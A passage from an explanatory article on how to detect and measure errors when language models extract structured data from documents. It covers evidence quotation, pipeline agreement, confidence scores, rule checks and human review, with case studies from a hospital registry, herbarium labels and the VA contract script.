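| reason_for_referral | Cough for 6 weeks, suspected bronchitis | "cough 6 wks" | yes | lets an overreach through |
| patient_phone | 01632 960500 | "01632 960500" | yes | lets a misplacement through |
| referring_doctor | null | none | nothing to search for | lets an omission through |

The search catches the invented allergy answer because the model had to invent the quotation too, but it misses the practice's phone number, which is a real passage cited for the wrong field. A stricter version could require every word of the value to appear in the passage. That would reject "suspected bronchitis", but it would also reject "weeks" where the form has "wks", and it would still accept the phone number. Requiring the passage to include the printed label or heading would help with the phone number,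 except on forms where the label is missing.

A second model can judge whether a passage supports a value, but such checks also delete correct values when the evidence is spread over several passages. If the system searches for the value in OCR text instead of on the page, a value that the OCR misread will still match, because the text contains the same error.

In Gurram's receipts, software could find about 61% of the values in the source, and those were right 35 percentage points more often than the others. Combined with the overall accuracy, this implies that about 63% of the values found were right, compared with about 28% of the rest. This suggests that finding a value in the source is useful evidence that it is right, but more than a third of the values found were still marked wrong.

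A match on a short value is especially weak evidence, because a "2" may appear in eight places on a receipt. Gurram divided the strength of a match by the number of equally good matches, so a "2" with eight matches counts an eighth as much as a value with only one.

Zhu and colleagues say that the search turns most invented values into detectable failures, but they report no accuracy figures for extraction, so the size of the effect is unknown. A correct final answer doesn't prove that the evidence is right. *Region-Guided Food-Package Evidence Extraction and Abstention-Aware Draft R3337 Screening* (2026) notes of its own results that a system can reach the right decision about a food product from faulty readings of the label.

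### Pointing to the place on the page

A system can return the page number and a box around the value instead of quoting a passage, so that a reviewer can look straight at the source. In LlamaIndex's ExtractBench, Zhang and colleagues give credit for word-level grounding only if the value is right and the box overlaps the correct one closely enough. For page-level grounding, they require the right value and the right page. The scores are F1 percentages.

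| System | Right box | Right page |
|---|---|---|
| LlamaExtract Agentic Plus | 46.4 | 84.9 |
| Reducto Deep Extract | 43.3 | 71.7 |
| Extend Max Context | 25.1 | 48.9 |
| Datalab | 2.0 | 48.5 |
| Chat models and coding agents | 0 | 0 |

LlamaIndex makes the system in the top row, so it has a commercial interest in a benchmark that scores grounding. But the top score is only 46.4%, which isn't flattering to its product, and a competitor comes within about 3 points. The systems in the last row score zero because they don't return boxes unless a developer adds that step, so the zeros don't show that the models are unable to locate a value.

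The word-level scores are also stricter than a reviewer needs. The area that the two boxes share has to be at least half of the total area they cover. If a box has the right size but sits too far to one side by a fraction $s$ of its width, this ratio is

$$\frac{1-s}{1+s}$$

which falls below one half when $s$ exceeds one third. For a three-digit number, that is about one digit. A reviewer would still find the number immediately, so some of the boxes that fail are probably good enough in practice. (Others may surround a similar value in the next row, which is a serious error, and the score doesn't separate the two.)

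Knowing the right page helps much less when the value is in a dense form or a long table. In long documents, the evidence can also be missing altogether. Extend's page-level score fell from 61.7% on short documents to zero on those with more than 50 pages.

### Agreement between pipelines

If two systems read a document independently and return the same value, it is more likely to be right. Let $a$ be the share of fields on which both return the right value, and $s$ the share on which both return the same wrong one. The risk among the values they agree on is

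$$\text{risk}=\frac{s}{a+s}$$

The check therefore depends on how often the systems make the same mistake. Two weak systems with different faults can be a better check than two strong ones with the same faults.

Naghavi, Hagmann and colleagues (2026), in *OCR-Based Field Extraction for Archaeological Pottery Metadata*, tested agreement on CENTURIA, a dataset they released in August of 507 scanned records of Roman pottery from Carnuntum in Austria. The records are mostly handwritten notes in abbreviated German. The researchers trained two OCR models, olmOCR2 and LightOnOCR, on 57 records. They then ran each model's text for the other 450 through both a set of manually written rules and the language model Qwen3-8B, making four pipelines.

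| Agreement | Fields | Share right |
|---|---|---|
| All four pipelines | 2,524 | 98.7% |
| Three of four | 92 | 55.9% |
| Two against two, settled by a rule | 114 | 43.0% |
| Unresolved | 271 | sent to review |

The pipelines also correctly left 4,649 fields blank. The system automatically accepted the 254 documents (56.4%) that had no unresolved fields, and 95.5% of the values in them were right. Most of the remaining errors came from fields where the pipelines only partly agreed. Values chosen by a majority of three were right barely more than half the time, so such a system should accept only unanimous values and send the rest to a person.

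Judging whole documents also makes the review larger than necessary. The 271 unresolved fields are under 4% of all fields, but they are spread over 196 documents. Reviewing only those fields takes much less work than rechecking all 196 records in full.

The four pipelines are not fully independent. Of the 696 errors that the language model made, 494 (71%) were in fields that it got wrong with both OCR models. Of the errors it made on olmOCR2's text, 90% also occurred on LightOnOCR's. Both OCR models do poorly on the same handwriting and confuse the same digits. When both read a rim diameter of 14 cm as 16, neither extractor can detect the error, and all four pipelines can agree on 16.

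However, systems that make an error in the same field do not always give the same wrong value. Only about 33 of the 2,524 unanimous values were wrong, so the systems must have disagreed on many of the shared errors, or those errors fell in fields that the agreement figures leave out. The 98.7% accuracy of unanimous values is still probably somewhat inflated. Naghavi and colleagues point out that the OCR models share their training records. The rule-based extractor is also the script that drafted the answer key, which experts then corrected.

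Agreement on a blank deserves less trust, because both OCR models regularly missed short marks such as "Üz", an abbreviation for a surface coating.

### The source of the 94% figure

Medical researchers have used two language models in the same way to extract data for systematic reviews. *Applications of Large Language Models in Medical Research* (Gong, Bang and Shin, 2026) reports that single models reach about 80% accuracy and that two models reach 94% when they agree. These figures come from different studies, so the 14-point difference doesn't measure the gain from adding a second model.

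The 94% comes from *Collaborative large language models for automated data extraction in living systematic reviews*, which tested GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, two models from early 2024, on publications about prostate cancer trials. On the test set, the models agreed on 342 of 391 answers (87%), and 94% of those were right. Where they disagreed, GPT-4 was right 41% of the time and Claude 50%. These figures imply that each model alone was right about 88% of the time. Accepting only the answers they agreed on therefore raised accuracy by about 6 points, but it meant sending the other 13% to a person.

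The check missed about 20 errors because GPT-4 and Claude gave the same wrong answer. GPT-4 made about 29 other errors where the models disagreed, so roughly four in ten of its errors passed the check.

The researchers then showed each model the other's answer and asked it to reconsider. This turned 25 of the 49 disagreements into agreements, of which 76% were right. Accepting these as well would raise coverage from 87% to 94% and the risk from about 6% to 7%. The extra coverage might be worth the added risk, but an agreement reached this way is much weaker evidence than one the models reach separately.

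Vivekanantha, Kahlon and colleagues (2026), in *Automated data extraction for systematic reviews using GPT‐5.2 and Google Gemini*, tried the same idea with newer models on eight studies of knee surgery. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro both got 315 of 384 fields (82%) fully right. Both were wrong in 15 fields and both only partly right in 28, mostly because they left out details. According to the abstract, at least one model was fully right in 95.1% of fields, but the counts in the paper's table add up to 339 fields, or 88.3%. This measure is little help in deciding which values to accept, because when only one model is right, someone still has to find out which.

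GPT-5.2 didn't get 56 fields fully right, and Gemini didn't get 45 of those fully right either. The two models may have left out different details, in which case comparing their answers would still flag the field. But the overlap is larger than in the 2024 study, and it seems plausible that as models improve, a growing share of the remaining errors comes from documents that are hard for any model.

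### Confidence scores

A single model can also supply a score. There are three common ways to get one:

- Token probabilities. The software averages the probabilities that the model gave to the tokens of the value as it wrote them.
- Stated confidence. The prompt asks the model to rate each value, for example from 0 to 100.
- Repeated sampling. The model extracts the value several times with some randomness, and the score is the share of runs that agree.

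Researchers compare these signals using the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen correct value has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Kumar, of Perfios Software Solutions, tested GPT-4o on invoices, with 267 values in the test set. Kumar compared some signals directly and first passed others through a classifier trained on invoices with known answers.

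| Signal | AUC, used directly | AUC, with a trained classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.692 | not tested |
| Token probabilities | 0.705 | 0.880 |
| Five repeated samples | 0.744 | not tested |
| OCR confidence and matches | not tested | 0.896 |
| All the classifier's signals | not applicable | 0.928 |

Kumar concludes that document quality predicts errors better than the model's own uncertainty. This is plausible because a model can assign high probability to a wrong character that appears clearly in the OCR text. But the fair comparison is between the two trained classifiers, which scored 0.896 and 0.880. With only about 71 wrong values in the test set, this gap could easily be due to chance. Training made a much bigger difference than the choice of signal. The classifier for token probabilities also uses the field type and the lowest probability within a value, so it can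 detect a single doubtful digit that an average would hide.

Repeated sampling costs five times as much here and gives only six possible scores, so ties become a problem again. It also can't detect an error that the model makes every time. *Large multimodal model‐based standardisation of pathology reports with confidence* (Alzaid, Pergola and colleagues, 2024) addresses this by combining sampling with a second prompt that asks the model to check its answer and state its confidence. With GPT-4 Turbo, the AUC reached 0.93 for the best field, but the method needed 30 responses per field, or 330 for a report with 11 fields.

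A variation that takes less compute is to prompt the model in two different ways. Kumar uses one prompt that goes through the fields in turn and another that has the model list what it finds in the document. If only the field-by-field prompt produces a value, the model may have made it up to fill the field. Adding the second prompt raised the AUC from 0.911 to 0.928. The test set was again small, but the idea is promising because it targets fabrication.

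The usefulness of stated confidence varies a lot between models. On Gurram's receipts, its AUC was 0.845 for Claude Sonnet 5, 0.684 for Qwen2.5-14B and 0.610 for Claude Haiku 4.5. Much of the difference comes from which fields each model answered. On the fields they had in common, the AUC was 0.691 for Sonnet and 0.621 for Haiku. Haiku also used only 13 different confidence scores. When Gurram combined stated confidence with other signals and aimed for a risk of 10%, the system could accept 32.6% of Sonnet's values, 16.7% of Haiku's and 14.9% of Qwen's. Thresholds and coverage figures from one model therefore shouldn't be applied to another.

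*Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) cites evidence from outside extraction that, for models trained with reinforcement learning, stated confidence is usually less reliable than token probabilities. In Kumar's test, the two were about equally reliable.

AUC measures only whether right values score higher than wrong ones. A model that gave every right value 99 and every wrong one 98 would have a perfect AUC. That order is enough if the developer sets the threshold on labelled documents. But the guessing threshold described earlier requires a probability, so the scores also have to be calibrated, meaning that about 90% of the values with a score of 90 are right. The scores from Kumar's full classifier were off by about 20 percentage points on average, and a correction fitted on separate data cut this to 3.4 points while hardly changing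 the AUC.

### Rules that software can test

Some errors can be caught by checking the values against rules that don't depend on the model. On an invoice, the line items should add up to the subtotal. On a referral, the patient's date of birth can't be later than the referral date. The clinic could also require the patient's phone number to differ from the practice's, which would catch the misplaced number that the quotation search missed.

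Many wrong values satisfy every rule, however. The table applies some invented rules to errors that Naghavi and colleagues found in the pottery records.

| On the record | In the output | Rule | Caught? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crate 1/76 | 1776 | a number, a slash, then 76 | yes |
| Crate 2/76 | 50/76 | a number, a slash, then 76 | no |
| Grünewald 1979 | Grünewald 1972 | must be on a list of known publications | yes, if the list has no 1972 work by Grünewald |
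| Rim diameter 14 cm | 16 cm | between 2 and 60 cm | no |
| Height 1.6 cm | 16 cm | between 1 and 60 cm | no |

A range check is good at catching errors of scale, such as a wrong unit, but the range has to be narrow. Checking that the amounts add up to the stated total is much more sensitive, because a single wrong digit in any amount makes the check fail. However, it won't detect that a model has swapped the prices of two items, because the sum stays the same. It will also raise a false alarm if the total includes a discount or delivery charge that isn't in the schema.

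BatteryLake has 26 such rules for the measurements in its datasets, which a program written by a language model converts into a standard format. One group of these rules checks whether the results are physically possible. For example, a battery should give back between 95% and 105% of the charge put into it. Zhu and colleagues say that in practice these rules catch the wrong units and reversed signs that pass an ordinary schema check, but they give no counts.

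When the converted data fails, the model receives the error report and rewrites the program. They argue that a bad program can waste attempts but can't add malformed data to the collection. That is true of data that breaks a rule, but a model that keeps retrying could also find a wrong conversion that satisfies all 26 rules, much as a retry loop on required fields can end with an invented name. For extracted values, it seems safer to send failures to a person, or at least to keep the first answer alongside the corrected one.

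### Human review

A person with the original page can catch errors that none of the automatic checks can, including a passage cited for the wrong field and a digit that every OCR model misreads. But someone who sees only the OCR text is missing the same information as the model. Even the scan isn't always enough. For 48 of the 507 pottery records, the annotators had to ask an archaeologist.

Zhu and colleagues calculate the error that remains after review as coverage times risk, which assumes that reviewers are always right. If reviewers miss a share $m$ of the errors they are shown, the number of wrong values left is

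$$\text{wrong values accepted}+m\times\text{wrong values reviewed}$$

In the example with 1,000 values, suppose reviewers miss 30% of the wrong values sent to them. At the lower threshold, 24 + 0.3 × 76, or about 47 wrong values, reach the database. At the higher threshold, 5 + 0.3 × 95, or about 34, reach it, nearly seven times the 5 predicted by the formula without reviewer errors. The stricter threshold still lets fewer wrong values through, but its advantage is much smaller than it appears when reviewer errors are ignored.

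The miss rate probably also depends on the share of wrong values in the review queue. That share is 38% at the lower threshold and 19% at the higher one. If the clinic has staff check all 1,000 values, only 10% are wrong, and somebody who has just confirmed thirty correct dates in a row is likely to read the next one less carefully. If staff therefore miss half of the errors, 50 wrong values remain, which is more than at the lower threshold, where they check only a fifth as many values. Gong and colleagues warn of a similar over-reliance on automated tools in medical research. None of the extraction studies above measured how many errors reviewers miss, so the rates in this example are illustrative.

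The layout of the review screen may matter too. In BatteryLake, the reviewer sees the value, the quoted passage, its source and the confidence score, and has to tick a final confirmation before the data can go in. This makes a correct value quick to confirm, but it could do the same for a wrong value with a convincing quotation, and one tick at the end doesn't prove that anybody read every row. For a few critical fields, the clinic could have somebody type the value from the page without seeing the model's answer, then use software to compare the two.

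Reviewers should also spend their time on answers where a review can make a difference. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) distinguishes the risk that an answer is wrong from the value of having a person inspect it, when there is time to inspect only some answers. The patient's smudged phone number is likely to be wrong, but a reviewer can't read the smudge either, so a call to the practice would be more useful. An allergy marked "None known" with 90% confidence may deserve review before a doubtful postcode.

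The review queue should also include important fields that the system left blank. Gurram's risk figures, for example, cover only the fields where the model returned a value, so they don't count omissions.

A clinic can measure how well its reviewers catch errors by adding known errors to the queue, counting how many they find, and removing them all afterwards. It should also have someone carefully check a random sample of the values the system accepted. If a sample of $n$ independent values contains no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about $3/n$ at 95% confidence. Three hundred correct values would therefore support a claim that the error rate is at most about 1%, while thirty would only support a limit of about 10%. The sample has to come from many documents, since the values on one form tend to be right or wrong together.

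## What working systems show

Organisations that extract data from their own records often can't use the strongest models. A hospital may have to keep patient data on its own computers, and a government office may be limited to the model it already has under contract. Results from such systems show what extraction errors look like in practice, although each result comes from a single institution or collection.

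### A lymphoma registry in Essen

*Configurable Clinical Information Extraction with Agentic RAG* (Çinar-Koraş, Bauer and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at the university hospital in Essen, Germany. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software searches a collection of documents and passes what it finds to a language model. In the agentic version, the model runs the searches itself and decides when it has enough evidence. Doctors define the fields, and for each one the model searches the patient's whole record and returns either a value with supporting passages or nothing. The model is Qwen3.6 35B, an open model that runs inside the hospital.

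The hospital first tried a simpler design that filtered documents by date, category or hospital visit. It failed because these labels were missing or wrong. In a check of about 15,000 documents, 36.5% had a recorded date more than a day away from the date in the text. Reading all of a patient's documents wasn't practical either, since the median patient has 52 and one has 2,542.

The researchers tested the system on a study of 99 lymphoma patients, with 74 fields for each. One of two physicians checked each of the 7,326 results, including the blanks, against the hospital's own systems. They accepted 96.4% of the returned values and 96.8% of the blanks.

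| Field type | Returned values accepted | Blanks accepted | Number of returned values | Number of blanks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Category | 98.3% | 99.1% | 2,892 | 1,563 |
| Number | 98.1% | 98.4% | 213 | 678 |
| True or false | 98.4% | 99.4% | 619 | 173 |
| Free text | 93.3% | 97.8% | 119 | 178 |
| Date | 91.8% | 69.8% | 392 | 202 |
| Table | 71.2% | 98.9% | 205 | 92 |
| All | 96.4% | 96.8% | 4,440 | 2,886 |

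Category fields make up 61% of the results, so the averages mostly reflect them. Empty date fields were wrong almost a third of the time, while empty tables were nearly always right. Most returned dates were right, but more than a quarter of returned tables had errors such as guessed dates or missing rows.

The errors were also concentrated in a few fields. Ten of the 74 fields accounted for 182 of the 253 rejections. Their error rate was 18%, compared with 1.1% for the other 64. The physicians most often rejected the date of death or last follow-up, for 44 of the 99 patients, followed by the timeline of treatments, for 40. Both depend on the whole record. For example, a date of last follow-up is right only if no other document mentions a later visit, so overlooking one letter can make it wrong.

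The system also excludes scans whose OCR text is too poor, which removes 10.3% of documents for the median patient and 52% for the worst affected. If a value appears only in an excluded scan, the field comes back empty.

Physicians labelled the error in each result they rejected, but these labels undercount omissions. Only 9 rejections are labelled as missed values, although the system wrongly left 92 fields blank. Most of these fields were dates, and the physicians labelled nearly all rejected dates "incorrect value", whether the system had returned a wrong date or none. The wrong blanks show that the system omitted 2.0% of all values in the records and 13.5% of the dates.

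The system almost never fabricated values. The physicians found one value in a field that should have been blank, and none without support in the cited passages. Small open models did far worse on the invented social media posts described earlier. Allowing blanks and requiring evidence for each value probably helped, but Çinar-Koraş and colleagues didn't compare their system with a simpler one, so the cause isn't certain.

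The true omission rate may be higher than 2.0%, because wrong blanks are hard to notice and only one physician checked each field. A specialist had also refined the field definitions on some of the study's patients, which may have raised the scores a little.

Of the 99 patients, 92 had at least one rejected field. A person therefore still has to check the registry's data, but the physicians reported completing each patient's record about three times as fast as before.

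### Ultrasound reports and a human extractor

The Essen researchers used physicians as the standard for their system, whereas *Who Fails Where?* (Li, Deslandes and colleagues, 2026) scored a person and three language models against the same answer key. The study used a schema of 185 fields and 49 ultrasound reports from a Canadian clinic on endometriosis, a disease in which tissue like the lining of the womb grows elsewhere. An ultrasound expert prepared the key, and the researchers had it double-checked. The models ran on a personal computer, so no report left the building.

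| Extractor | Fields right | Approximate errors per report |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical research assistant | 98.4% | 3 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 86.0% | 26 |
| Llama 3 8B | 80.5% | 36 |
| Mistral 7B | 78.9% | 39 |

The assistant rarely misinterpreted the medical content. Most of its mistakes were in data entry, such as reading a nodule's three dimensions correctly but not splitting them across the three fields the database requires. A simple rule can catch that error.

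The best model, gpt-oss-20b, was strongest on dates (97.3%) and numbers (92.7%). It was weaker on free text (80.0%) and categories (77.3%), where it left out values, misread negated findings and matched medical terms to the wrong category. A rule can't detect these errors, because "present" is as valid an entry as "absent".

Li and colleagues conclude that people and models have complementary weaknesses, and that people should concentrate on the fields that need clinical judgement. The advice is sensible, but there is little evidence that the model does better than a person at anything. The schema has only eight date and number fields, and Li and colleagues describe the model's accuracy on them as near-human. The figures by field type are also inconsistent with the overall score of 86%, since they average about 78% when weighted by the number of fields.

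Still, the assistant's errors show why one person's entries make a poor answer key. A perfect system would score 98.4% against those entries, losing points for splitting the nodule's dimensions correctly because the assistant got them wrong. Having a second person enter the same reports would expose many slips, but not those that both people make because they misunderstood the same instruction.

In some fields, the clinic's database uses both 0 and "NA" for findings that were either not detected or not recorded. Li and colleagues score the two codes as the same answer, which is fair to the models because the codes overlap in the original data. But this scoring hides a distinction that could matter to a doctor, and a researcher who later counts patients without nodules can't tell whether the doctor looked for them.

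The model did much worse than its average on a few reports, getting less than 65% of the fields right because the layout was unusual or the report contained many negated or conditional findings. Someone used to correcting one field in seven could easily miss that more than a third are wrong. Telling the model which seven fields mattered most raised its mean accuracy only from 87.0% to 88.8%, a small change next to the differences between reports.

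### Student transcripts and unusable output

*Evaluating Structured Information Extraction with Open Models* reports much lower scores for the test on applications to a German master's programme. The European Union's AI Act classifies an admissions system like this as high-risk because it can affect who gets a place. Besides the OCR pipelines described earlier, the researchers tested five open vision-language models on images of the transcripts.

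| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 32B | 0.473 | 0.574 | 0.509 |
| Ministral-3 14B | 0.480 | 0.565 | 0.508 |
| Qwen3-VL 32B | 0.441 | 0.573 | 0.487 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.021 | 0.018 | 0.015 |
| LLaVA 7B | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

Of the 35 combinations of models and OCR engines, only four had an F1 above 0.5, and about three quarters were below 0.25. The low scores are partly due to two scoring rules.

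The first is the rule described earlier, that a course counts only if all four of its values match the key. If a model got each value right 85% of the time, independently of the others, only 52% of its courses would count. A model can therefore have an F1 of about 0.5 and still be fairly accurate on single values. Some answers also depend on a convention. One transcript gives 3 credits for the theory part of a course on operating systems and 1 for the practical part, and the key accepts only the 3. If a model adds them up, the whole course is marked wrong.

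Under the second rule, if an output contained extra text or an extra column, or lacked a required field, the researchers replaced it with an empty table. On the transcript with the most relevant courses, one extra column would leave a model with no credit for any of the 44. The reported F1 is therefore the average F1 on usable outputs multiplied by the share of outputs that are usable. The Structured Output Benchmark's scores combine the two in the same way.

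The researchers think malformed output is the most likely reason for the scores of Gemma and LLaVA. If so, we can learn almost nothing from these scores about how well the two models read transcripts. Gemma may have scored 0.015 because it reads as well as Qwen2.5-VL but returns a usable table only 3% of the time, or because its tables are usable but nearly all wrong. A developer would fix the first problem with a short clean-up script and the second with a different model.

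There is a good argument for counting an unusable output as a complete failure, because a strict pipeline gets nothing from an output it can't parse. But an admissions office would notice a missing table and have somebody read the transcript, while a wrong grade in a valid table could go straight into the decision on an applicant. The rule makes the missing table look at least as bad as the wrong grade, which is harder to catch. Reporting the share of usable outputs separately from the F1 on them would be more informative.

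### Herbarium labels since 2024

Botanical collections have tried language models for several years on the old labels of dried plants, which give details such as the species, collector, place and date. Guralnick, LaFrance and colleagues (2024), in *Ensemble automated approaches for producing high‐quality herbarium digital records*, compared GPT-4 with a program that used hand-coded rules, and then combined the two. They checked eight important fields on 100 typewritten American labels.

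| Method | Omissions | Commission errors | Labels without errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 92 | 7 | 37 |
| Rules | 100 | 93 | 15 |
| Both combined | 46 | 22 | 50 |

The combination made 46 fewer omissions than GPT-4 alone but 15 more commission errors, so it is the better choice unless a commission error is more than about three times as bad as an omission. A single accuracy figure would not show this trade-off.

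GPT-4 made only 7 commission errors, but it may still have made things up more often than that. Guralnick and colleagues define a commission error as content that belongs in another field, which is closer to misplacement than to fabrication. They marked a field as not applicable if the label's OCR text had no value for it. They also accepted a country that GPT-4 had added from its own knowledge unless it was clearly wrong. They skipped labels with illegible OCR text, where a model would have been most likely to guess.

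GPT-4 also invented 265 field names across the full set of 2,128 labels. The prompt asked it to use the standard names for biological collections but didn't list them, so the model returned names such as "locationState" instead of "stateProvince". A fixed schema prevents the model from inventing field names.

Newer studies use other models instead of GPT-4, but their results are hard to compare. *Automated information extraction from plant specimen labels* (Wen, 2026) used PaddleOCR and a DeepSeek model on Chinese labels. The pipeline got 95.4% of fields right on printed labels and 64.7% on handwritten ones. Wen scored only the fields that appear on each label, so these figures don't measure fabrication either.

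Wen found that the OCR engine's confidence was only weakly correlated with the accuracy of the final fields (0.32 on printed labels), and concluded that the language model corrects many OCR errors. That may be true, but nearly all the printed labels had high confidence scores, and such a narrow range weakens any correlation. About a third of the fields on the handwritten labels were wrong, yet a confidence cutoff of 0.9 let 45% of those labels through without review.

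Abbad, Ariouat and colleagues (2026), in *HERBIOME*, report a much lower score on 450 French specimens. Their OCR model had a character error rate of about 4% on small pieces of text, and GPT-4o mini then sorted the text into fields. The finished fields scored an average of 0.44 out of 1, with half a point for a partly correct value. One reason for the gap is that a low character error rate still leaves many words wrong, and about 31% of the pieces in the OCR test had at least one error. On a full sheet, the software also has to find the labels and put the words in order. Family and genus names were among the weakest fields, because one wrong letter can make a Latin name incorrect.

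The pipeline leaves missing fields as empty text rather than inferring them, but the average score combines omissions, misreadings and inventions. In a later review by some of the same researchers, *A comprehensive review of detection, optical character recognition, and structuring methods*, Abbad, Ariouat and colleagues (2026) note that the field still lacks standard benchmarks and comparable measures. The difference between 95.4% and 0.44 therefore doesn't show that one pipeline is twice as good as the other.

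In *SpeciMate*, Stenhouse and Thrall (2025) describe an application that Australia's national science agency built for its collections. When reading labels, it sometimes invented values, such as "John Doe" for the collector or the same wrong value for several specimens. They say that such errors are now very rare with good models, but give no counts. Curators can sort the results as a table, which makes repeated values and unexpected blanks easier to see.

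Their prompt for plant specimens also handles inference well. If the label has no coordinates, the model may estimate them from the description of the place, but it has to write "AI" in a separate field that records the method. A researcher can then leave those coordinates out of an analysis.

### Contract values at Veterans Affairs

None of these studies traces what happened when somebody relied on a wrong value. The clearest public case comes from the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs hospitals and clinics for former soldiers. In March 2025, Sahil Lavingia wrote a script there to find contracts that the VA could cancel, which he called "munchable". He was a software engineer working for the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting group then led by Elon Musk. The script used older OpenAI models and flagged more than 2,000 contracts, ProPublica reported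 that June.

The script first had a model extract details such as the contract number and total value, then had it judge whether the contract directly supported patient care. ProPublica found from the code that, in both steps, the model received only the first 10,000 characters of each document, or about 2,500 words. Lavingia said he had to use an older model that the VA already had under contract.

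The script valued about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, although some were worth as little as $35,000. ProPublica calls these values hallucinations, although its explanation suggests that many were not made up. In some cases the model copied an irrelevant number from the page, a misplacement that a better model would have helped with. In others it correctly copied a misleadingly large amount from an outdated version of the contract, which a better model would not have fixed.

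The extraction step was also largely unnecessary, because public databases such as USASpending already list the value of federal contracts. The script could have looked up each contract by its number.

Blank fields can cause harm even when the model reports them correctly. For one contract, the model marked every field "not found", which should have stopped the process. Instead, the second step assumed the contract was for administrative support and flagged it. The contract was actually for maintaining ceiling lifts, which staff use to move patients safely. The instructions gave the model no option for reporting that there was too little information to judge.

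By June 2025, ProPublica had identified at least two dozen flagged contracts that the VA had since cancelled, including one for maintaining a gene-sequencing device used to develop cancer treatments. So the script's output reached the people who made the decisions, but no published evidence shows that a wrong contract value caused a cancellation. The script flagged contracts mainly for being too far from patient care or for covering work that VA staff could supposedly do themselves, and neither judgment depended much on a contract's value.

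Lavingia acknowledged mistakes and said that nobody cancelled a contract without human review and that VA staff later corrected the wrong values. The VA told ProPublica that its staff, including experts responsible for the contracts, reviewed each one at several levels. Outsiders can't easily judge how thorough those reviews were. Before Lavingia arrived, some employees had only a few hours to defend a contract, and an internal email limited the justification to 255 characters. Democrats on a Senate committee later counted 655 cancelled contracts, more than were on the lists the VA had given them. ProPublica also reported that two senators then asked the department's inspector general to investigate.

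The public learned of the errors only because a source gave reporters the code and some of its results. According to the Global Investigative Journalism Network's *How ProPublica Exposed a Flawed AI Tool ‘Munching’ Hundreds of Veteran Contracts*, the reporters read the flagged contracts, looked them up on public websites and tried to speak to people who knew what each was for. Anyone with the script's output could have done the first of these checks in minutes, because the same value in more than a thousand rows is a clear sign of a fault.

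### Different errors, found by different people

The most common error varied with the task, and so did the person who was in a position to notice it.

| Records | Main errors | Who found them |
|---|---|---|
| Lymphoma registry | missing or wrong dates, incomplete treatment timelines | physicians who checked every result |
| Ultrasound reports | omissions and wrong categories | researchers with an expert's answer key |
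| Student transcripts | courses with at least one wrong value, unusable outputs | a program that compared courses with a key |
| Herbarium labels (2024) | omissions | two of the researchers, who read 100 labels |
| VA contracts | wrong amounts, judgements made without information | VA staff, according to Lavingia, and reporters |

Fabrication isn't the main error in any row, although its rate is very high in some benchmarks. The Essen result is good evidence that a system can avoid fabrication, but the herbarium studies aren't, because Guralnick and Wen both left out the fields where it could have occurred. All the systems except the VA script could also leave a field blank at every step.

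The Essen physicians were best placed to notice an omission because they could search the rest of the record. A VA reviewer who saw only the list would have had to open each contract to notice one.

### What to measure first

For someone starting with their own documents, a benchmark score is less useful than a few hours with a small sample. These checks would have revealed most of the problems above:

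1. Compare the length of each file with the length of the text that the model receives. This would show the VA's limit of 10,000 characters and the scans that the Essen system excludes.
2. List the most frequent values in each column. It takes one database query to find "John Doe" or $34 million.
3. Count the outputs that don't parse or don't fit the schema, and keep them separate from wrong values.
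4. Have two people enter the same 20 documents without seeing the model's output, and settle their differences from the page. This produces a small answer key and shows how often people make mistakes on the same task.
5. Score returned values and blanks separately for every field, and include the worst scans.

Twenty documents are enough to find the bad fields. If a field is wrong with probability $e$, the chance of seeing at least one error in $n$ documents is

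$$1-(1-e)^n$$

A sample of 20 documents has a 98% chance of containing at least one error in a field with an 18% error rate, like the ten worst fields in Essen, but only a 20% chance if the field's error rate is 1.1%.

Blank fields need a separate sample, because 20 documents may contain very few blanks for some fields. The clinic could take 30 referrals where the system left the allergies field empty and read each form in full. If these blanks were as unreliable as the empty dates in Essen, about nine of the 30 forms would contain an allergy entry that the system had missed.
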